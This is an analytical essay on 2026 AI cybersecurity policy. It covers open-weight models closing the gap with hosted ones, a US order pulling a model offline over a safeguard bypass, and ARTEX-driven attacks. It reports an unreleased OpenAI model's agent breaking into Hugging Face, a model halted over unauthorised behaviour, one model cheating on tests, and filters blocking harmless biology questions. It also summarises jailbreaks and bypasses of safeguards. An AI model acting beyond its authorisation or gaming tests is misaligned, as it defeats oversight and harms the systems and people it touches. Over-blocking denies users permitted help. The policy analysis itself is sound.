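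In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta could ask websites to take them down, but it could not find and erase every copy. LLaMA was weak by today's standards and did little harm. A thief who took the weights of Mythos 5 would be more likely to keep quiet, and the developer might not know to warn anyone.

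A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training on its answers, which is called distillation. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 in part by distilling US models on a large scale. Moonshot has not responded, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, and some experts doubt the claim that it distilled Fable. If the accusation is true, a hosted model's abilities can end up in weights that anyone can download. Safeguards that stop the hosted model from writing exploits would also keep those exploits out of a competitor's training data, but they could not stop the competitor from copying its ordinary programming skill.

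### Policy on open weights

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration examined how much risk open weights add to that from hosted models and existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish weights. In June 2026, officials wanted safeguards from Anthropic that no publisher of open weights could provide.

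The EU's AI Act imposes the same safety duties on all developers of models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones, whether or not the weights are open. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should consider how they will release a model when they decide whether its safeguards are robust enough, so refusals that are adequate for a hosted model may not be adequate for one that anybody can retrain. Developers also commit under the Code to protecting a model's weights from theft until they publish them. The commitment doesn't cover a model less capable than one that people can already download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain nothing new, but it means that each release of a stronger open-weight model reduces the number of models that developers must protect.

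China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which its cybersecurity standards committee revised in September 2025, treats misuse of open-source models as a risk to manage and does not prohibit their release. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of AI tools that discover vulnerabilities. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. It is unclear how much these rules would delay the next strong model from a Chinese laboratory.

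CAISI tests Chinese models but has no power over their developers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's safeguards and security as mixed. Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the order against Anthropic, and published its weights on June 16. CAISI finished its assessment on July 8. Even if its findings had been much worse, CAISI could not have recalled the copies people had downloaded in those three weeks.

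OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the US government to consider restricting open releases that depend on unauthorised distillation. Both would gain commercially from such a rule. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that any ban would be futile because nobody could enforce it, and that governments should prepare for powerful models without guardrails. A ban could still keep cloud companies and law-abiding businesses from offering a model, but the attackers it was meant to stop would be the most likely to ignore it.

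### The gap in late 2026

If attackers can soon download a model as good as Fable 5, strict demands on Fable 5 achieve little. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals who run a capable model privately could direct teams of hacking agents through every stage of an attack. No company would see their requests or be able to close their accounts. In Anthropic's June comparison, Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon researchers' code. This offers some support for the argument, but those flaws were easy to find, and the argument's strength depends on how well open-weight models do on hard tasks.

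Researchers usually express the gap as the age of the hosted model that an open-weight model matches.

| Open-weight model | Test | Hosted model with a similar result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Writing exploits for Chrome | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

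AISI put the gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it has since narrowed. AISI is more confident in its result for the short tasks than in its result for the simulated networks, because it has 70 short tasks and only a few networks. It also warned in July that the comparison did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

For a few weeks, Kimi K3 appeared to be well behind the leading US models at cyberattacks. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76% with their outer safeguards switched off. The US models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack in one of ten attempts,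 compared with six or seven for the best hosted models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, giving only selected security partners access in the meantime. Anthropic later found that simple techniques got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of its simulated tests. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor, but CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 earlier in September and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

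GLM-5.3 performed so similarly to Mythos Preview at writing exploits for Chrome that the difference could be chance. Anthropic's researchers also gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws, which it combined into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing, which cost $20.40, and 20 minutes of a person's attention (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

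On this evidence, the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind on cyber tasks in late 2026. That estimate describes only one laboratory's model. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on the harder exploit test, where GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time. The gap may also be larger for long attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage scenarios in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since April, so an open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview would still trail the best.

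Price will not deter attackers for long either. At the developers' list prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What a delay of months is worth

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best hosted models before attackers have similar ones without safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during this period. If they repaired a vulnerability before late August, GLM-5.3 could not help anyone exploit it on an updated computer.

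But finding flaws is now much faster than repairing them. Resilient Cyber cites the security company Endor Labs, which found that maintainers had patched fewer than 5% of thousands of recently validated flaws in open-source software. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, received about 550 private vulnerability reports a week in January 2026 and over 3,000 a week in May, and its staff needed weeks instead of days to process them. After a flaw is repaired, people still have to install the repair.

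How much a delay helps therefore depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Suppose they fix half of the remaining flaws every six months. After four months 63% would still be open, and after seven months 45%. If they fix only 5% every six months, the figures are 97% and 94%, so the three extra months make hardly any difference.

The delay is still a good reason to have strong safeguards on hosted models. Without them, attackers would have had something like GLM-5.3's abilities on June 9, when Fable 5 came out, instead of about eleven weeks later. Fable 5's safeguards were imperfect, but an attacker had to find a bypass, keep it working and avoid notice, none of which is necessary with a downloaded model. Making these safeguards perfect would have added much less protection, and for tasks that GLM-5.3 can do, that extra protection would have lost most of its value by the end of August.

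Keeping a hosted model offline until its safeguards are perfect shortens defenders' head start. The 18 days of the June order were about 15% of a four-month gap, though some defenders may still have had earlier versions of Mythos. This reasoning does not necessarily apply to biological weapons, because AISI measured only cyber abilities and people cannot be made immune to a new virus by sending out a patch.

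Defenders would gain more from each month of the gap if they fixed flaws faster. In the summer of 2026 the Linux Foundation started Akrites, a project in which more than 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, find and fix flaws in critical open-source software. Akrites also takes on essential programs that no longer have a maintainer. Flaws in these programs would otherwise remain unfixed, however long attackers had to wait for a better model.

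## National security arguments and political reactions

When a government takes a hosted model offline, defenders lose access to it as well as attackers. In June 2026, the Trump administration believed that attackers stood to gain more from Fable 5 than defenders, but many security professionals thought the order mainly hurt defenders.

### The case for taking Fable 5 offline

In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick cited export laws but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The best argument for the order must therefore draw on officials' other remarks and what Anthropic had said about its models.

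Anthropic had reserved the hacking ability of Mythos for vetted organisations, and only safeguards kept the public from using it. If a bypass completely defeated them, the vetting would be pointless, because anyone with an ordinary account would have the same model. Anthropic had said in April that such a model was dangerous, so officials hardly needed to prove it.

They also had a recent reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. According to the White House, Anthropic had given an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls over this a couple of weeks before the order. A source close to Anthropic said that the case involved a global telecoms company and that Anthropic withdrew the access without needing a threat. Even so, a foreign service that could reach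 a model limited to vetted partners could reach a publicly sold one far more easily. It would also have the staff and patience to look for ways to bypass the safeguards, and no reason to report them.

An agency that wants to judge a bypass needs people who can reproduce it and try it on other models, and the government may not have had enough of them. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* mentions doubts about how much cybersecurity talent remained in the administration after several departures from the White House and the sidelining of the country's top cyber agency. Anthropic, by contrast, employs the people who built the safeguards, holds the logs and earns money from the release. Legal scholars call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "least-cost avoider", and many of them think it should bear the burden of prevention. On that view, Anthropic had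 to show that Fable 5 was safe, even if the government had not shown that it was dangerous.

The government could also argue that it can restore a model later but cannot undo an attack. Suppose officials see a 10% chance that a bypass is as serious as they fear, and that a serious one would let attackers do $1 billion more damage a day than they could with other tools. The expected damage is then $100 million a day. If withdrawing the model costs its users $40 million a day, officials should withdraw it, even though they are probably wrong about the bypass. But if three days of tests reduce the chance to 2%, the expected damage falls to $20 million a day and officials should restore the model. This reasoning supports acting before there is proof, as long as officials use the time to find out more.

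Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, disputed the claim that the bypass had released Mythos. He told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, that the White House seemed alarmed by the ability to write "proofs of concept", small programs that show a flaw is real. He said that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn these into fully autonomous attacks, and that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and ask for all its security bugs. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so this difference must come from safeguards that Amazon's technique left working. If Stamos was right, the safeguards had failed only in part. An official could answer that UK AISI's testers had already got Fable 5 to carry out several consecutive steps of an attack before the launch, so a more complete failure might have been close.

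Anthropic had an answer to the charge that it had itself called the model dangerous. Its April warning was about a model without Fable 5's safeguards, and on June 12 it argued that the safeguards made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models". The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on the safeguards working, which officials doubted.

The shortage of government experts is not a strong argument. An agency that cannot examine a bypass also cannot judge how serious it is, and making the developer responsible does not help if nobody in government can evaluate the developer's answer. CAISI did have people who could test Fable 5. Its favourable view of the original safeguards became public only when the government lifted the order.

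### The open letter

Stamos organised the open letter against the order. The letter went to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on Sunday, June 14. More than 40 people had signed it by that evening, and nearly 150 had within days. According to SC Media, the signatories include the chief executive of the security company Sophos, a principal engineer at Google and a former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency.

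The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also do what had alarmed the government. Gold reports in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* that Stamos, who had seen the research, wrote on X that it contained "some valid findings but no unique capabilities" that would justify such a reaction.

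An official could reply that in Anthropic's tests Opus 4.8, which is on the signatories' list, was far worse than Mythos 5 at writing working exploits. GPT-5.5 is a better example for the signatories. Its cyber abilities were closer to those of Mythos Preview, and it was still on sale in June, two months after UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for it. The government would have trouble explaining why a disputed bypass of Fable 5 justified an emergency order when a universal jailbreak of a comparable model did not.

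The signatories added that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and that the Chinese government probably had better models in private. GLM-5.3 confirmed the claim about open-weight models in August, but the claim about private ones was a guess. Officials could accept both claims and still argue that a lead of a few months is worth protecting.

The letter described the behaviour in Amazon's report as secure code review, which the signatories did not consider an offensive ability. But Stamos acknowledged to Axios that attackers can use a proof of concept as a blueprint for code that breaks into a system. An attacker would also use the same harmless wording as a programmer, so an ordinary request doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Because most people making such requests are legitimate users, a restriction would mostly affect them. Whether the restriction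 is worthwhile depends on how much the answers add to what attackers can get elsewhere. The argument about code review therefore depends on the argument that other models can do the same.

The signatories' most political claim was that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, made the same complaint to SC Media, saying policy binds defenders but not attackers. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, objected that the letter's statements "contradict each other". If GPT-5.5 and Opus do the job equally well, defenders could have switched to them and lost little. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down an ability they had earlier presented as a threat.

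Korman's objection is good, but the letter's two claims can both be true if Fable 5 was no better than its rivals at the simple task in Amazon's report and much better at larger jobs. Korman also pointed out that most defenders had never had access to Mythos. They therefore lost only Fable 5, which blocked so much security work that the signatories themselves called its protections a source of humour. Project Glasswing's members lost Mythos 5, which they could use for the work that Fable 5 blocked. The argument about disarming defenders is therefore strongest against the part of the order that covered Mythos 5, which the government relaxed first.

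Fable 5 was still useful to ordinary defenders for repairing code, where they were further behind than with finding flaws.

The letter's supporters also feared the precedent. Stamos told Axios that the government had established that "American models can't do defensive security research", and other experts warned that developers might remove abilities that defenders already relied on. Anthropic wrote that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but only after the government dropped its demand for safeguards that nobody could bypass. Those releases therefore don't show what the demand would have done.

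Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* reports that the signatories wanted regulators to consult industry and academia, make rules through a democratic process, give companies "appropriate time" to fix problems and restrict models no more than public safety requires.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi, a critic of the order, concluded from Katie Moussouris's account that there had been no jailbreak. He still thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked, and that the White House needs the power to demand this and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency. His position fits the calculation above, in which a short pause can be right even if the alarm proves false, but it does not support an order without an end date.

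### The attacks of autumn 2026

Both sides had predicted how attackers would use AI, and within months there was evidence to check those predictions against. In July 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer released ARTEX, a program for penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A user types a goal in plain language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi.

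On November 13, the FBI warned that criminals and other attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also compromised ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which gave them access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The security company CrowdStrike found that a Chinese group had used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The engineer took the program down on October 8, but others had already made thousands of copies.

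Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country's organisations on cyber defence, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, covered the warning on November 24, as did Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC said programs like ARTEX, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", made the attacks cheap. An API lets other software use a hosted model, and these resellers sell that access without permission.

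These attacks support the administration's fear of foreign intelligence services. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to a group aligned with the Chinese state. Russian groups have been retraining open models for their own intelligence needs, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The FBI also found that ARTEX lets people with very little expertise run complex attacks, as officials had feared a public model with Mythos's abilities would.

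But most of the attackers did not need an American model. The FBI examined copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that a typical attacker could already get everything the tools provided. An absolute guarantee for Fable 5 would not have prevented attacks run on open models.

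Developments in the autumn also raised problems for the open letter's argument. Its signatories were right that attackers had good alternatives to Fable 5. But the NCSC said that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, so most victims needed basic maintenance more than a Mythos-class model. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. If he is right, giving both sides a better model may not favour defenders as much as the signatories assumed.

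The FBI's findings provide some indirect evidence that safeguards on hosted models push some attackers towards other models. ARTEX would have worked with Claude or GPT, but most of these attackers chose something else. The FBI attributed the popularity of the DeepSeek models to their abilities, their low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails" when attackers describe their work as penetration testing. However, price could explain much of this pattern, and the FBI could study only the copies that it or other investigators found. Pushing attackers to other models also helps only while those models are worse.

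Attackers who buy or steal access to a hosted model are a different problem. Amazon set up decoy computers that recorded ARTEX agents between October 3 and November 5. In the most prominent campaign, thieves stole the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then used them to run models that searched for more keys. Someone with a stolen key passes the account checks because the key belongs to a legitimate customer. A nationality check like the one the June order required would also fail if a thief in another country used an American firm's key. Refusal training, classifiers and monitoring still apply to every request, whoever owns the key, so these attacks are a reason to keep improving them. Judging how well these safeguards worked this autumn would require data on how often hosted models refused the attackers and how often the attackers got round the refusals.

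Newer hosted models have made the government's argument stronger than it was in June. In tests UK AISI published on December 1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every run they completed, while OpenAI's summer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. An attacker who could do the same to real networks could threaten even organisations that had followed the NCSC's advice. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that these tests, run without the models' cyber safeguards, do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

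### The president and his officials

Trump had been reluctant to regulate AI before the June executive order, which asked companies to volunteer their most advanced models for cybersecurity checks before release. According to Gold, he put off signing it at the last minute because he worried it would "get in the way" of American innovation.

On June 17, five days after the order against Anthropic, Trump said at the G7 summit in France that the talks with the company were "going fine". Axios (2026) then published an interview in which he was asked whether Anthropic or Amodei was a threat to national security. He answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." Trump had left the summit thinking Amodei was "nice" and "smart", and he praised the company for responding quickly and responsibly. He also said that a "competitor and a part owner", meaning Amazon, had turned Anthropic in. He did not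 rule out using the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents emergency powers over private industry, but doubted he would need it.

The president's opinion of Anthropic improved before the company announced its repair, a new classifier, on June 30. Trump said that Anthropic had changed how it behaved towards the government. Other officials also talked about the company's conduct. One told Axios that Anthropic had "screwed us", and a senior official quoted by Fox Business blamed the company's "recklessness". Trust is a legitimate consideration when an agency depends on a company to report its own failures, but these remarks are poor evidence of how dangerous the bypass was.

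On November 12, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had told Amodei in June that he was making a bad decision, turned his criticism to China. He said that Iran had used "a Chinese model" in cyberattacks that knocked out refrigeration in French supermarkets, and that Chinese models are dangerous because "they don't have guardrails on them". He offered no evidence for the link, and Chinese state media denied it. According to Freedom Bunker, he later told CNBC that AI attacks all come from Chinese models. That claim goes well beyond the FBI's finding that such models were the most common among the attackers it studied. If Bessent is right about the danger, stricter demands on American companies will do little to reduce it.

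### Congress and the demand for a legal process

Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, both Democrats, and Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they took no position on whether Fable 5 was dangerous but asked twelve questions about how the Commerce Department had decided that it was.

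The members asked what factual basis there was for the claimed risk from foreign military intelligence, which tests the department had relied on, and who had carried them out. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had evaluated all of them against one standard. Honest answers about the other models would have done much to settle the dispute over capability gain. On fairness, the members asked whether officials had requested a voluntary pause from Anthropic and given it the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what criteria the department would use to restore access, and who would decide.

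They requested a reply by June 26, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to some partners. In July, Jeffrey Kessler addressed some of the same points about evidence and procedure in remarks to Congress. The question about criteria mattered most to other developers, who need to know what could bring a similar order against them. Lutnick's June 30 letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls, so it left that question unsettled.

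Specialists outside Congress had the same complaint. Jessica Tillipman, a dean at George Washington University who works on government procurement law, accepted that national security requires discretion, but was struck by the "absence of any meaningful process". She predicted that an administration that governs this way will cause the heavy regulation it wants to avoid. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that favours AI safety, told Gold that the approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

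Anthropic asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases. It wanted a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and complained that the June order was none of these. The company had commercial reasons to prefer predictable rules. It had recently filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of more than $900 billion, and a law would presumably bind its competitors too. Its proposal is still a better answer to the government's best argument than a plain objection would be, because the company concedes that officials may sometimes have to stop a release. A statute could have set out what evidence the government needed, how long Anthropic had to respond and who would hear an appeal, though it would not have made the two sides agree about Amazon's report.

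### Rival companies and allied governments

The White House soon asked OpenAI, which might have expected to profit from the absence of Fable 5, to limit its own next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Executives and researchers at Nvidia, Adobe and Zoom signed the open letter. An industry source told Defense One of "general unease" about using export controls to gain leverage over AI companies. Amazon's position was unusual because it had prompted the order but, as a major investor in Anthropic, stood to lose money from it.

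*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a critical article in *Foreign Policy in Focus*, attributes the government's reversal partly to competition, since a ban on one model is hard to sustain while others offer comparable abilities. Competition may have influenced officials, but they also got a new classifier and a list of commitments in return for lifting the order, so the reversal does not prove that they had come to see the ban as useless.

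The order made no exception for allies. As worded, it even covered the British officials at UK AISI who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick was travelling with Trump that week to the G7 summit, where the other leaders all represented countries whose citizens had lost access. Americans had lost access too, but US organisations began to regain Mythos 5 on June 26. Project Glasswing's members abroad had to wait longer for a tool they had been using to protect their own systems.

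The British government turned its attention to safeguards in the autumn, after attacks on its institutions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that AI had apparently enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government has not publicly identified the tools involved. Burnham called for international safeguards, including independent oversight, openness from developers and protection against access by bad actors. Britain plans to seek agreement on them during its 2027 G20 presidency.

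Blaise Metreweli, who heads Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, made a similar appeal on December 5. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* quotes her as saying that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere". American officials could have used the same words to defend the June order, but she concluded that no country can make AI safe alone, whereas the order treated every foreigner as part of the risk.

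### The Pentagon dispute

A few months before the administration called Fable 5's safeguards too weak, the Pentagon complained that Anthropic's limits were too strict and wanted the company to change its models' guardrails for military use. Anthropic would not allow its products to be used for autonomous weapons and surveillance operations. The Defense Department then named the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products it considers a danger to its own systems. Axios described the label and the June order as treatment "typically reserved for foreign adversaries". Anthropic and parts of the government were still in court over the label when the June order arrived.

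There is a good argument that the government's demands on Anthropic are compatible, even though it seems to have punished the company first for having too many safeguards and then for having too few. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were completely unrelated. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use, while the Commerce Department wanted stronger limits on use by others. Governments make the same distinction with explosives, which they supply to soldiers but keep out of ordinary shops, and Anthropic makes it with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials also applied the same debatable principle in both disputes, that the government, not the company, should have the final say on national security.

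The two labels are harder to reconcile. The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk, which told the armed forces not to depend on the company. But analysts at the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were using Mythos and stood to lose it in June. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because an unreliable supplier can still make the best product. However, the agency's use of Mythos makes the label look more like a penalty for refusing the Pentagon's terms than a judgement about the product.

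The disputes may also have affected how companies think about safety. Anthropic suffered for its limits in one case and for a gap in its safeguards in the other, so other developers might conclude that good relations with officials protect them better than good safeguards do. *Foreign Policy in Focus* called the two actions a "double-pronged attack" that harmed American security.

The demands conflict if officials meant literally that nobody should be able to remove the safeguards. If a developer found a way to build such safeguards into a model's weights, the Pentagon could not remove them either and would have to pay for a separate model. Anthropic can offer some customers looser limits because many of its safeguards are outside the weights, where its staff can switch them off. A government that wants one model to serve both soldiers and the public therefore needs safeguards that authorized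 people can remove, and has to rely on vetting and the security of the weights to stop everyone else from removing them.

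## How release decisions have changed since June 2026

A developer whose safeguards are imperfect can withhold a finished model, release it only to vetted users, sell it to everyone with filters that also block many harmless requests, or sell it and repair bypasses as people find them. Companies used to make this choice largely alone, but US officials have taken part in it since June 2026. In November, Anthropic said it had stopped releasing its most advanced new models to the public until its filters improve.

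### Four ways to release a model with imperfect safeguards

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, meaning actions nobody asked the model to take. A company that withholds a model gives up the revenue, leaves defenders without a tool and never learns what outside users would have discovered about it.

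A withheld model can still do damage. In July, an AI agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began in an internal test that used a model OpenAI had not released.

Anthropic limited Mythos to vetted users. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that on June 2 the company said 150 more organisations in 15 countries would get access. This approach excludes most of the market and most defenders, since a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a free program is unlikely to be on the list. It also depends on the vetting to keep others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, reports that a group on the chat platform Discord got into Mythos Preview on its first day. The same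 article cites a Reuters report in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claimed that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos.

Fable 5 is the obvious example of wide filters. To guard against a few dangerous users, it blocked harmless biology questions from students and doctors. The advantage of wide filters is that the company can correct such a mistake, as Anthropic did in August, whereas it could not have taken back dangerous answers.

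OpenAI relied on repairing GPT-5.5's safeguards and kept the model on sale after UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. This approach gives users a more useful model, but it doesn't protect anyone from the first person to use a new bypass. That risk may be acceptable if the worst likely result is a minor software flaw, but not if it is a new virus.

### Voluntary review and the first users of GPT-5.6

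President Trump signed his executive order on AI on June 2, a week before Fable 5 came out. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order* reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that companies had pushed for 14. Worry about Mythos prompted the order, and much of it was about helping defenders. CGTN (2026) reports that the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software vulnerabilities and ways to fix them.

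The order gave officials no power to stop a release. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, welcomed it but said the government needed that power. David Sacks had phoned the president to warn that the measure would slow innovation, according to Politico. Within weeks, Sacks was defending another order that took Fable 5 off the market.

A 30-day review is long enough to find a bypass. A team working eight hours a day could fit about 29 searches as long as the one GPT-5.5 needed into the 22 working days of a typical month. Repairs take longer. Anthropic needed most of three weeks in June to train a classifier against one technique and have it tested, so the review might allow only one round of finding a serious bypass, fixing it and checking the fix. A month would be tight but useful if officials wanted developers to repair what the testers found.

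OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early test of how voluntary the review was. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, says that while the talks over Fable 5 continued, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked the company to begin with a small group of partners and would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science and technology office. OpenAI then shared its plan with senior officials, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned the company not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. Altman hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later and told staff that OpenAI had made clear the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

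Officials treated the two companies' safeguards very differently. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch, yet no official is known to have asked OpenAI to rule them out. In the same month, officials told WIRED that Fable 5 could return only if nobody could get around its safeguards. The difference makes some sense if restricting access to approved customers was a substitute for strong filters, which is also how Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5. But after GPT-5.6 went on general sale that summer, only its filters, its refusals and OpenAI's monitoring limited the public's use of its hacking ability.

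### The August framework

In August, the administration produced a framework to carry out the June order, with testing up to 30 days before release, but did not publish the details. On September 9, a coalition of advocates wrote to Trump that the framework "must be public" (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to the most advanced models.

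It is reasonable to keep the exact test questions secret, because a company could train its model to pass them and an attacker could learn what the testers had missed. Those risks don't justify keeping the procedure secret. Outsiders could safely know which models a developer should submit, which agencies have to agree, how long they may take and what kind of finding leads to an objection. Secrecy is likely to be hardest on smaller companies, which have complained about the framework. Large laboratories can ask their contacts in Washington what the testers expect, but start-ups don't have those contacts and have no document to consult.

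The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also points out that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. If five leading laboratories each released a frontier model every two months, and one team needed the full 30 days to test each model, CAISI would have 30 models to test and 900 days of testing to do each year. It would need at least three teams, even if they worked every day. With fewer teams, officials would have to shorten the tests, skip some models or delay releases.

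### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text. It describes four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
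- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls independently
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the others

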